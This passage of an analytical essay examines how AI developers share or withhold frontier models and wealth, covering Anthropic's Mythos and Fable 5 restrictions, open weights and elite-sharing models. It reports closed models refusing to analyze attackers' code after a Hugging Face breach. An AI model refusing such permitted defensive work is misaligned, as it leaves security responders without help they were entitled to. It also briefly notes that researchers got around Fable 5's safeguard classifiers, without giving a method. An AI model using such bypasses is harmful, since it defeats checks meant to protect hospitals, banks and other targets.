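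Developers have a strong financial reason to sell widely, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating any cash overall, and a developer in that position can't afford to limit its product to a small group.

But each answer also uses scarce hardware. When Anthropic launched a new model in June, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity. An outsider could easily mistake such rationing for a wish to keep the model exclusive.

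Developers also use new models before anyone else does. Anthropic's protein designers used a model called Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, while most biology questions from the public went to a weaker model. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates, which Anthropic is now investigating. Safety can explain the difference in access, since the company presumably trusts its own staff more than strangers, but the company also got a head start on some possibly valuable drugs.

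Zuckerberg writes in an essay that the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also argues there that any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to AI that improves itself will fall behind, and that Meta must devote enough to stay competitive. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI may do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. All three companies therefore have uses for a model they might not want to sell. As with the Chamberlens' forceps, outsiders learn about an unreleased model only if its owners mention it.

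### How Anthropic restricted Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Attackers could have used the same skill against hospitals and banks.

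Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. It said it eventually wanted all its users to have models this capable, but first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous output.

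Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released such a model to the public as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved partners could use the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

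The safeguards were strong but crude. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way to bypass them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In October Anthropic widened the program for security professionals and split it into three access tiers.

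Safety explains this sequence well. Anthropic eased the limit once it had safeguards, and its first partners included Google, a direct competitor that a company guarding its lead would have wanted to exclude. The partner list is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Google is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and neither OpenAI nor Meta is named. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), a blog post by an independent software developer, accepted the company's reasoning.

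*Behold Mythos!*, an article in an AI newsletter, mentions observers who suspected that Anthropic restricted the model to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already fixed the two described above. Developers can check for themselves whether a reported flaw is real, so the danger was probably real too, even if Anthropic also benefited from talking about it.

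Anthropic may not have given up much income either. If it was as short of hardware in April as in June, it could not have served many more customers. A company that cared only about income might also have waited, because a disastrous attack using its model would have badly hurt its business.

The release makes it unlikely that developers seek status from owning what others can't have, because they are selling the technology to hundreds of millions of people. But a developer can take pride in having built the best model, and like the Cornish engineers, it can prove this only by letting others see the results. A developer that wants this kind of status has reason to give people access while keeping its methods from rivals who might overtake it.

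### When the government decides

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process.

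The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

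Competitors benefited from the shutdown. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its model GLM-5.2 a day after Fable 5 went offline, and its shares rose 33%. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* adds that Zhipu cited the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. We would expect this from Snidal's argument about many rivals.

### Limits on building rival AI

Fable 5 also had a limit, invisible to users, that would make its answers worse when a request seemed aimed at building a frontier model. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than one organization in a thousand.

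AI researchers were furious. Within two days, Anthropic apologized and said that users would now see when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, but it kept the limit.

Anthropic has given three kinds of reason for this limit, which concern safety, income and power. The original document linked it to the danger of AI that speeds up its own improvement. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later gave the other two reasons, citing terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models and saying the company didn't want to help foreign adversaries erode America's lead in chips.

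Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed a way to tell these reasons apart. He argued that if the aim is to slow self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it to build better AI and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing, because only people behind it would be using the model for that work. Anthropic made the limit visible but didn't announce any such restriction on itself.

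That isn't proof of selfishness, because Anthropic may believe that it will be more careful than its competitors and that slowing only them would therefore make the world safer. But every competitor can believe the same about itself, so the belief is a poor guide to which company should lead. The newsletter that reported the dispute compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing programs on Windows.

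This restriction fits a desire for status better than any other in this section. It affects the few people whom the company's leaders probably compare themselves with, and almost nobody else. But those people are also its commercial competitors, so we would expect the same limit from a company that cared only about income.

### Publishing the weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run and change the model without permission. The developer can't withdraw the model later, update its safeguards or see who is misusing it.

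In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build it, and some officials considered restricting Chinese models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open-weight models. It compares them to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

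The table shows six of the companies involved. The descriptions of their place in the race are rough.

| Company | Main source of income | Among the leaders in AI models? | Signed the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | No | On the first day |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | No | On the first day |
| Meta | Advertising | No | On the first day |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Yes | Over the following weekend |
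| OpenAI | Access to its models | Yes | Over the following weekend |
| Anthropic | Access to its models | Yes | No |

In this small group, support for openness closely tracks a company's place in the race, though not exactly, because SpaceX, which isn't among the leaders, also signed late. The letter asked the government not to restrict open-weight models but didn't oblige anybody to publish one. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both companies as warning policymakers about the risks of such models.

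Whether a company gains from publishing its best model's weights also depends on what else it sells. Suppose it earns 100 a year from selling access to the model and would lose half of that by publishing, but free AI would raise the profits of its other businesses by 10%, because people would buy more chips or spend more time on its apps. Publishing then pays off if the other businesses earn more than 500 a year. If they earn 1,000, the company gains 50 overall, and if they earn 100, it loses 40.

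By this reasoning, we would expect Nvidia to support open weights regardless of how its executives feel about status, and OpenAI and Anthropic to be reluctant. Google is the exception because it signed late despite having enormous other businesses.

#### Meta

Meta's record is the best test of whether a company's views change with its position, because its views on openness have changed twice. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future and would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025, as Meta began a new attempt to build the most advanced AI, he said it would have to choose carefully what to open. In August 2026 Meta promised to "resume" releasing some open models. It was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would follow with a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported.

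Meta seems to close its models when it hopes to lead and open them when it is behind. But it was also behind in July 2025, so its hopes may have changed rather than its position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with rivals that didn't publish their models. Openness could have contributed to this, since a company that gives its models away earns less from them and helps its competitors learn.

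Meta's releases match what it says about access better than what it says about control. Users can download and change Muse Glimmer, but The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out that they don't get everything that went into making it. Most people would use Meta's AI on Meta's computers, where the company can change or withdraw it. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls this "a terminal to the king's computer". Daly mainly objects that Zuckerberg presents only two options, control by a small elite or distribution by Meta, and leaves out others such as independent audits and publicly funded research.

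#### OpenAI

Altman and Pachocki write that a future can't be good if a few institutions control most of the capability and benefits. In August 2026, Altman also warned against giving up too much liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took the warning as a criticism of Anthropic.

OpenAI has spread access very widely, which fits those words, but it hasn't spread control nearly as far. It published two open-weight models in 2025 but has kept its most powerful ones closed. It explains that open models are part of making access democratic but need a national framework, which it hasn't described in detail. A sceptic would say that OpenAI supports openness only until it would lose customers.

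#### Anthropic

Anthropic has never published the weights of a model. In a statement the company published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why it hadn't signed the letter. He said Anthropic had never wanted a ban on open-weight models and called the harmless ones a public good. But he doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

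Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Critics thought this was self-serving. The investor Bill Gurley said open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd for AI companies to object to distillation when they had faced lawsuits for training on pirated books.

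Some evidence supports each side. The measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a developer that can't withdraw or monitor its model would probably find safety tests harder to pass. But Amodei opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Anthropic also held the same view of open weights when it was a small company well behind OpenAI, so its competitive position doesn't explain its caution.

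Withholding models can also reduce safety. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, closed American models refused to analyze the attackers' code. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 analyzed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. The incident illustrates how a careful restriction can keep a tool from the people the restriction is meant to protect, though one case can't show whether openness helps defenders more overall.

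### Promises to share wealth

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth that AI creates. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Altman called the plan a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

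Whether the fund counts as sharing depends mostly on who pays for it. OpenAI left that open, saying that policymakers and AI companies should decide together. If the government buys shares at the market price, the existing owners give up nothing and may gain, because a large new buyer pushes prices up. If the companies donate shares, the owners' stakes shrink.

The fund would also have to be very large to matter much to each person. One trillion dollars divided among 340 million Americans is about $2,900 each. At a return of 4% it would pay each of them less than $120 a year.

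Futurism objected that the plan would tie poor people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, and that workers need health care, food and housing instead. The first objection is only partly fair because the fund would hold a range of investments, though its payments would still fall in a crash. The proposal also suits a company that would rather share some income than face limits on what it builds. The survey of technology founders found the same willingness to share income and reluctance to accept limits.

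OpenAI has already set aside some wealth through its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. The Foundation itself decides how to spend its money, and it said it would first commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks.

Meta's main promise is a $1 billion fund for communities near its data centers. Axios reported that Zuckerberg hoped the fund would reduce opposition to building them. If so, Meta is sharing with people who can obstruct its plans, much as European elites gave more people the vote when they feared revolt.

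Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest personal promise, each pledging to give away 80% of their equity. A founder with a $10 billion stake would keep $2 billion. Under the formula that includes admiration, and assuming the gift barely changes what outsiders have on average, the founder would give this much only if *g* exceeded 1.61, which means the admiration would have to be worth as much to them as becoming five times richer.

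Few people value praise that much, so it seems more likely that the founders care about the causes they will support, or that the last $8 billion would hardly change their lives. The formula assigns the same value to every fivefold increase in wealth, which is hard to believe for fortunes that large.

The pledge suggests that the founders don't care much about their rank among the world's richest people. It is weaker evidence about whether they care about status within the group, because all seven hold roughly equal stakes and have promised the same percentage, so none would fall behind the others. They may also keep much of their power over the company.

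### Who controls the companies

Extra votes can let founders give away much of their wealth and still keep a strong say in their company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes a plan to give Anthropic's seven founders such votes before the company sells shares to the public. Each founder owns a modest stake, so without extra votes they would have limited influence among the new shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to directly own Anthropic stock.

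If each founder owned 2% of the company, they would hold 14% between them. Giving away 80% of their shares would leave them with 2.8% of the votes if the shares were ordinary, and more if they carried extra votes.

The Next Web mentions that Meta and Snap have similar arrangements. Companies usually defend them as protection from impatient shareholders. That argument has some force here, because shareholders who wanted quick profits might have objected to holding back Mythos. But the same votes would protect founders who wanted to keep power for its own sake.

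The trust is some evidence against the less flattering explanation, since founders who cared only about power would not let other people choose most of the board. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the trustees are in practice. It also depends on who would have to agree to change the trust's power, which has no end date but can be amended.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation controls the company, which has a legal duty to consider its mission as well as its profits. OpenAI completed this arrangement in October 2025, having changed its plans as a result of almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors had pushed for conventional shares, and OpenAI had said it could not raise as much money as it needed without them.

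Zuckerberg wrote that nobody should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and to check that each release meets them. On paper, this limits his power. But he also describes Meta as a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the shareholders' vote can replace directors who oppose him.

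None of the three companies gives its users or the public a vote. The closest thing to public control is government action, which in June took a popular product away from customers worldwide without a public explanation of the details.

### How well the models fit

The next table applies the tests for telling an elite's motives apart to three of these decisions.

| Test | Restricting Mythos in April | Limiting help with building AI | Keeping the best models' weights closed |
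|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the company exclude? | Everyone except vetted defenders | People building frontier models | Everyone, though most can pay for access |
| Can outsiders pay to get in? | Only if the company approves them | No | Not for the weights |
| Does exclusion have a lasting cost? | No, only about nine weeks of lost sales | Very little | Probably not, since selling access earns more |
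| Does the limit end when the stated reason does? | Yes, for most uses | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Motives that fit | Safety, perhaps with income | All four | Income, power and safety |

No row is evidence of a status motive alone. The third row is also a reason for caution, because these companies have rarely had to give up much to withhold something.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is an exception. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defense contractors from using its products. The simplest explanation for the refusal is concern about how others would use the technology. The refusal lost Anthropic customers and angered a powerful government, so income doesn't explain it unless the company expected to gain even more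 from its reputation. Status doesn't explain it well either, since generals are unlikely to be in the founders' reference group.

Frieden and Silve's six features explain fairly well what the companies generally share and keep, if we treat the price of access as a tax that the developer collects. Programs that customers build with a model complement the developer's business, while other frontier models compete with it, so the companies welcome almost every use except building a competitor. Training a frontier model costs so much that few others can enter the market, so a developer has more to gain from running its model itself than from letting others run it.

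Copying is the main threat to AI developers. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Publishing a model's weights would make things worse, because customers could run the model elsewhere without paying the developer, much as producers move abroad or hide to avoid a tax. AI also affects nearly all of the economy, so companies with large businesses outside AI have more reason to consider how cheap models would help those businesses.

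Models of rival elites also fit. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, and Anthropic writes in its announcement of Project Glasswing that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead. Both openly express concern for relative gains. Like Grieco's states, both companies say they need the lead for security, and Meta adds that customers always want the most advanced model, but neither company cites status as a reason.

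But these models assume that one elite makes the decision. Within three weeks in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, an investor's researchers found a weakness in it, the government forced it offline, and negotiations brought it back. No one could have predicted that sequence from how much any one person valued status, because founders, trustees, investors and officials each had some control and probably had different motives.

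The models also have no good way to represent danger. In the sharing condition, giving outsiders a technology raises their holdings. But giving everyone Mythos without safeguards might have lowered those holdings, because attacks could have destroyed more than the new users gained. In that case, both an elite that cared deeply about other people and a selfish one that feared for its own systems would withhold the technology.

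These companies could publish models that are no longer dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models from 2023 that free ones have long since surpassed. Publishing the weights of one would lose the company hardly any sales and give attackers nothing new. If a company still refuses, danger probably isn't the reason. It may not want competitors to learn how it builds models, or it may not think the publicity is worth the effort. Neither would show that the company cares about status, but publishing its old models would make its safety argument for keeping the new ones much easier to believe.

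## Whether elites would share if AI made them vastly richer

AI developers in 2026 still depend on customers, investors and staff. If AI did nearly all the work people do now, its owners could become thousands of times richer while needing hardly anyone else. Some writers think everyone else would do well even then, because sharing would cost the owners little.

### The argument from abundance

The hopeful argument has four premises. First, AI will enormously increase its owners' wealth. Second, a person can use only so much, so beyond some point more money barely improves an owner's life. Third, a tiny fraction of these fortunes would make everybody comfortable. Fourth, at least some owners care a little about other people. If all four premises are true, the owners will give, and even a small gift will be enough.

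In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine (2024) calculates that if American billionaires spent just 1% of their wealth on people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times before this could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by about 65,000. At 3% growth a year, they would take about 375 years. At 30%, the rate Maresca assumes once AI arrives, they would take about 42 years. If wealth doubled every six months, they would take eight years. Giving 10% instead of 1% would reduce the number of doublings needed by just over three. As long as the billionaires give something, the waiting time depends much more on growth than on the share they give.

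In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander tells anxious, well-off people in Silicon Valley that they would be fine even if a few oligarchs ended up owning everything. He notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, and jokes that the worst they could expect is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The joke understates the amount, since 10% of our galaxy's roughly 400 billion stars would be five stars for each of 8 billion people.

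Neither calculation shows that the owners would share their wealth. Amodei's pledge is evidence only about what he would do, not other owners, and an oligarch who had made no pledge might keep every star.

### When a tiny gift is worth making

We can test the argument by adding altruism to the earlier sharing condition. Let a member's payoff be

*v*(*x*) + *s* ln(*x*/*y*) + *a* ln *y*

As before, *x* is the member's holding, *y* is what each outsider holds and *s* is the status weight. The number *a* measures how much the member cares about outsiders' holdings for the outsiders' sake. The function *v*(*x*) is the value of the member's own holding, and it has a ceiling however large *x* gets.

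For example, *v*(*x*) could be *x*/(*x* + *c*), where *c* is enough for a comfortable life and the ceiling is 1. Giving away 1% then lowers *v* by about 0.0025 for a member who has exactly *c*, but by only about 0.00001 for a member with a thousand times as much.

Suppose the elite gives away 1% of its wealth, and this multiplies each outsider's holding by 100. The ratio falls to just under a hundredth of what it was, so the member loses 4.615*s* in status. The outsiders' gain is worth 4.605*a* to the member. When *x* is very large, the change in *v* is too small to matter, so the member gives only if *a* is greater than about 1.002*s*.

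A member will therefore give only if they care more about outsiders' fortunes than about being ahead of them, though a slight difference is enough. Becoming even richer doesn't change this, because the condition no longer depends on *x*. Abundance removes the member's income motive for keeping the 1% but leaves the status motive as strong as it was.

If the member instead compares themselves only with other members, who don't give, the gift lowers the member's status by only about 0.01*s*, and *a* only has to exceed about 0.002*s*. If all the members give 1% together, none of them falls behind another, and any altruism is enough.

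The first threshold also depends on measuring status by ratio. Suppose one person in a hundred belongs to the elite, each member has 10 million and each outsider has 10. If each member gives away 1%, or 100,000, they can raise 99 outsiders to about 1,000 each. The ratio falls from a million to about 10,000, but the member's rank stays the same and the gap shrinks by only about 1%. It's hard to imagine that someone ten thousand times richer than most people would feel they had lost status.

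These thresholds are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* or *s* for people this rich, and a different formula would give different numbers. The best hint comes from the game in which about half of Charness and Rabin's participants paid to put a stranger far ahead of them. Under this formula, people would do that only if their *a* exceeded their *s*, but the game involved tiny sums.

### Wants that never run out

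The test assumes that *v* has a ceiling. The blog post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* gives a reason to doubt this. Extra years of life may keep their value, unlike extra rooms in a mansion, which soon stop being worth much. In a distant future where people live until their energy runs out, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. An owner who expected to live a billion years would lose ten million of them by giving away 1% of their galaxies.

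If *v* rises in proportion to *x*, the owner's loss from giving 1% grows with their wealth, while the status and altruism terms stay the same. A sufficiently rich owner then refuses, however large *a* is. If the gift is a fixed size, the loss in years stays the same, so greater wealth makes the owner neither less nor more willing to give. An owner who won't give up one year for strangers when expecting a thousand years still won't when expecting a million.

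Wants can grow without limit but more slowly than wealth. Suppose *v*(*x*) is *b* ln *x*, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Then *v* has no ceiling, but the threshold for giving rises only from 1.002*s* to 1.002*s* + 0.002*b*. Wants that grow faster than this can still rule out giving a percentage of wealth. If *v*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, giving 1% lowers *v* by about half a percent. That loss keeps growing with wealth, so a sufficiently rich owner refuses. But a gift of fixed size, such as $500,000 for each person, lowers that owner's *v* by less and less as their wealth grows. Greater wealth makes such a gift easier unless wants grow at least in proportion to wealth. Someone whose wants grew in proportion would be as happy with a coin toss between dying now and living 2,000 years as with a certain 1,000 years, and few people today would take that bet.

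The richest people in the future might be the least willing to share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that once people have satisfied their limited wants, any unlimited ones will account for most of their spending. It also argues that people with limited wants will prefer safe resources near Earth and trade away risky claims to distant ones. People with unlimited wants would then end up owning most of the universe, even if they were rare at first. Unlimited wants need not be selfish in the usual sense. An owner might hope to fill as many worlds as possible with their own culture or religion, and every star they gave away would leave less room for it.

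### When many people each care a little

The thresholds above also assume that the elite makes a single collective decision. If the elite in the example has a thousand members and only one gives, the gift is spread over 99,000 outsiders and raises each of them from 10 to about 11. Even if the giver compares themselves only with other members, *a* has to exceed about 0.1*s*, roughly 50 times the earlier figure. In an elite of a million, *a* would have to exceed about 100*s*.

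Forethought, a research organization, calls the underlying problem one of moral public goods. These are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, but that nobody values enough to fund alone. In its model, people can buy three things. "Basics" are ordinary personal goods, and each extra dollar of them is worth less than the last. "Self-sims", simulations of oneself, stand for anything that only the buyer values. "Consensium" stands for something everybody values, such as new civilizations of flourishing people. Each person's payoff is

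√*b* + 0.025*p* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *b* and *p* are the dollars that person spends on basics and self-sims, and *g* is the total that everyone spends on consensium. A dollar of self-sims is therefore worth 5 billion times as much to its buyer as a dollar of consensium.

Forethought compares three ways of dividing and spending $100 trillion.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
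| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| The same people, spending by agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person deciding alone stops buying basics at $400, where another dollar of basics would add only 0.025 to their payoff, and spends the rest on self-sims. Under the agreement, everyone else matches each dollar a person puts in, so that person gets $10 billion worth of consensium for it. That is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. Each person's payoff rises from 260 to 505 even though they are all as selfish as before.

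Such an agreement is more promising for a broad population than for a small elite. With these numbers, it is worthwhile only if at least 5 billion people join. An agreement among the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would multiply each dollar by only 3,000, so they would sign only if they valued a dollar spent on their private projects less than 3,000 times as much as a dollar spent on the shared one. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible. A few thousand owners might therefore fund nothing for other people, even if they all cared about them and could trust one another.

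The result doesn't hold for every kind of preference. People today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to causes, whatever those causes achieve per dollar. If they continue to do so, neither agreements nor the number of people who own the wealth will make a difference. That would count against Forethought's model but support the argument from abundance, since Laine's calculation requires only that people keep giving 1% as they get richer.

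Concentrated wealth can lead to more giving to a shared good than widely held wealth when people want only a limited amount for themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 units to spend, and nobody has a private use for more than one. A single owner who cares even slightly about the shared good keeps one unit and gives 999. If a hundred people own the same wealth and each puts their own first unit before the shared good, at most 900 units are left for it. Forethought also finds that under some preferences with diminishing returns, a single owner gives more than many owners who decide separately but less than many who coordinate.

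Coordination is hard because everyone would like the others to pay. Forethought models a contract under which each signer pays a dollar if at least 90% of people sign. If 100 million people each value a shared dollar at 0.1% of a private one, the contract succeeds about 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each person would pay $1 for something worth $900 to them. Forethought doubts that better contracts can fully solve this. People who expected such a contract could even change their own values so that they no longer cared, and let others pay. Forethought therefore favors wide ownership together with governments that can tax.

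It also considers whether a lone ruler might give anyway. If the universe contains vast numbers of similar minds, a ruler could treat their own choice as evidence of what those minds will choose. Spending on something they all value would then suggest that many others were doing the same. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, so it isn't much to rely on.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave large parts of space untouched.

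### When the powerful no longer need people

Laine thinks many readers missed the essay's main point, which was about incentives more than about how rich the rich would be. For the past few centuries, a state that wanted to be strong needed skilled workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to thrive. It also needed enough people to keep working and enough soldiers to keep obeying orders, so strikers and soldiers had some power over it. Once AI does the work and the fighting, a state has little to gain from educating people and can ignore them at little risk. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops this argument in a series of essays. Its title refers to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect their people because they don't need to tax them.

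This objection differs from the one about status. If helping people is nearly free, a ruler who has no reason to help them also has little reason not to, so a small amount of kindness would be enough for the ruler to help.

Competition between states could discourage sharing, however. Laine worries that states which spend less on people and more on AI will outgrow the others. How far a generous state falls behind depends on whether it gives people a percentage of its wealth or a fixed sum. Suppose two rival states would both grow at 30% a year, but one gives its people 1% of its wealth every year. After 50 years it has about 40% less than its rival. If it gives 10% every year, it ends up with less than 1% of its rival's wealth. But if it pays a fixed sum each year, equal to 1% of its original wealth, it never falls more than about 4% behind, because the payment soon becomes tiny compared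 with its wealth. Rivalry is therefore a much greater threat to people's share of the wealth than to their comfort.

Laine sees democracy as people's main protection, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Laine also cites the history book *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from deliberate policy.

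LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about institutions. Marx saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating capital, and predicted a crisis. Today wages are far higher, inequality is lower and more people have political power. LawAI attributes this to liberal institutions, which it says helped produce industry and also steered countries away from the worst outcomes.

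Elites supported schools and extended the vote partly because they needed workers and feared revolt. AI could weaken both reasons, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Some owners might still want people around. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, Alexander imagines plutocrats who each rule a planet and compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. In that case status would encourage sharing, because a ruler without subjects would have little of it. But such a ruler would have no reason to share control. Alexander also suggests that people might live in virtual worlds where anyone could be the richest person around. That might satisfy owners who enjoy feeling richer than others, but not those who want to actually be richer.

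### Relying on the owners' generosity

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, the economists Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a "philanthropic equilibrium." In it, the owners of the robots value one another's cooperation and happen to cooperate only with owners who give to the rest of the population every year. Everyone else could then live well without any government policy.

Suppose owners cooperate only with owners who give, cooperation is worth 5 a year to each owner, and the gift costs 1. An owner who stops giving saves 1 and loses 5, so each keeps giving. But if they all agree to drop the condition, each saves 1 and keeps the 5. The people who live on the gifts have no part in that agreement. Trammell and Ho point out that such a renegotiation, or a shock to the pattern of past behavior, could end the arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

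Trammell and Ho arrange the alternatives by how much control over capital each one gives to ordinary people. A universal basic income gives people cash and leaves the capital with its owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own. In the option that gives them the most control, citizens would own machines and could shut them down with built-in switches, much as workers withhold their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho offer the switches mainly to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge the danger of putting such devices in critical infrastructure.

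Trammell and Ho think a basic income may be less fragile than many people fear. The worry is that it is nearly as fragile as philanthropy, because it lasts only while the state chooses to pay it. But nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others in effect punish them by paying the taxes that fund the courts. Such an arrangement could continue indefinitely.

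Old people are a weaker example than they seem, because they vote in large numbers and every worker expects to grow old. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better example, and rich countries do support them. But the state still needs the taxpayers and voters who demand that support. Nobody has seen whether it would last if almost everyone received it.

In the historical cases, elites mostly shared access but kept control, which suggests that the most secure of these arrangements would meet the most resistance. This pattern also makes timing important. Laine wants people to lock in the benevolence of their institutions while they still have leverage, and Trammell and Ho warn that fewer options may be politically feasible later.

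### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which nearly everyone becomes rich but some people stay far richer than others. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

In the scenario in Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), every American receives a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. The dividend is tied to the production of computing power, so it grows with the economy. That makes it much more generous than a fixed sum, but it would also put a state at a disadvantage against a less generous rival. In the scenario, the two rival countries address this by restricting growth together.

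The dispute concerns the epilogue, in which everyone receives a claim to a share of space and can sell it. People who are rich on Earth when AI arrives could therefore buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that discussing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* accepts that the scenario would be better than most futures. But it argues that a permanent underclass is not tolerable merely because its members would be rich by today's standards, when they might die a thousand times sooner than the largest owners. It also warns that people who expect AI to freeze the distribution of wealth will grab what they can beforehand and oppose any safety measure that might delay their payday.

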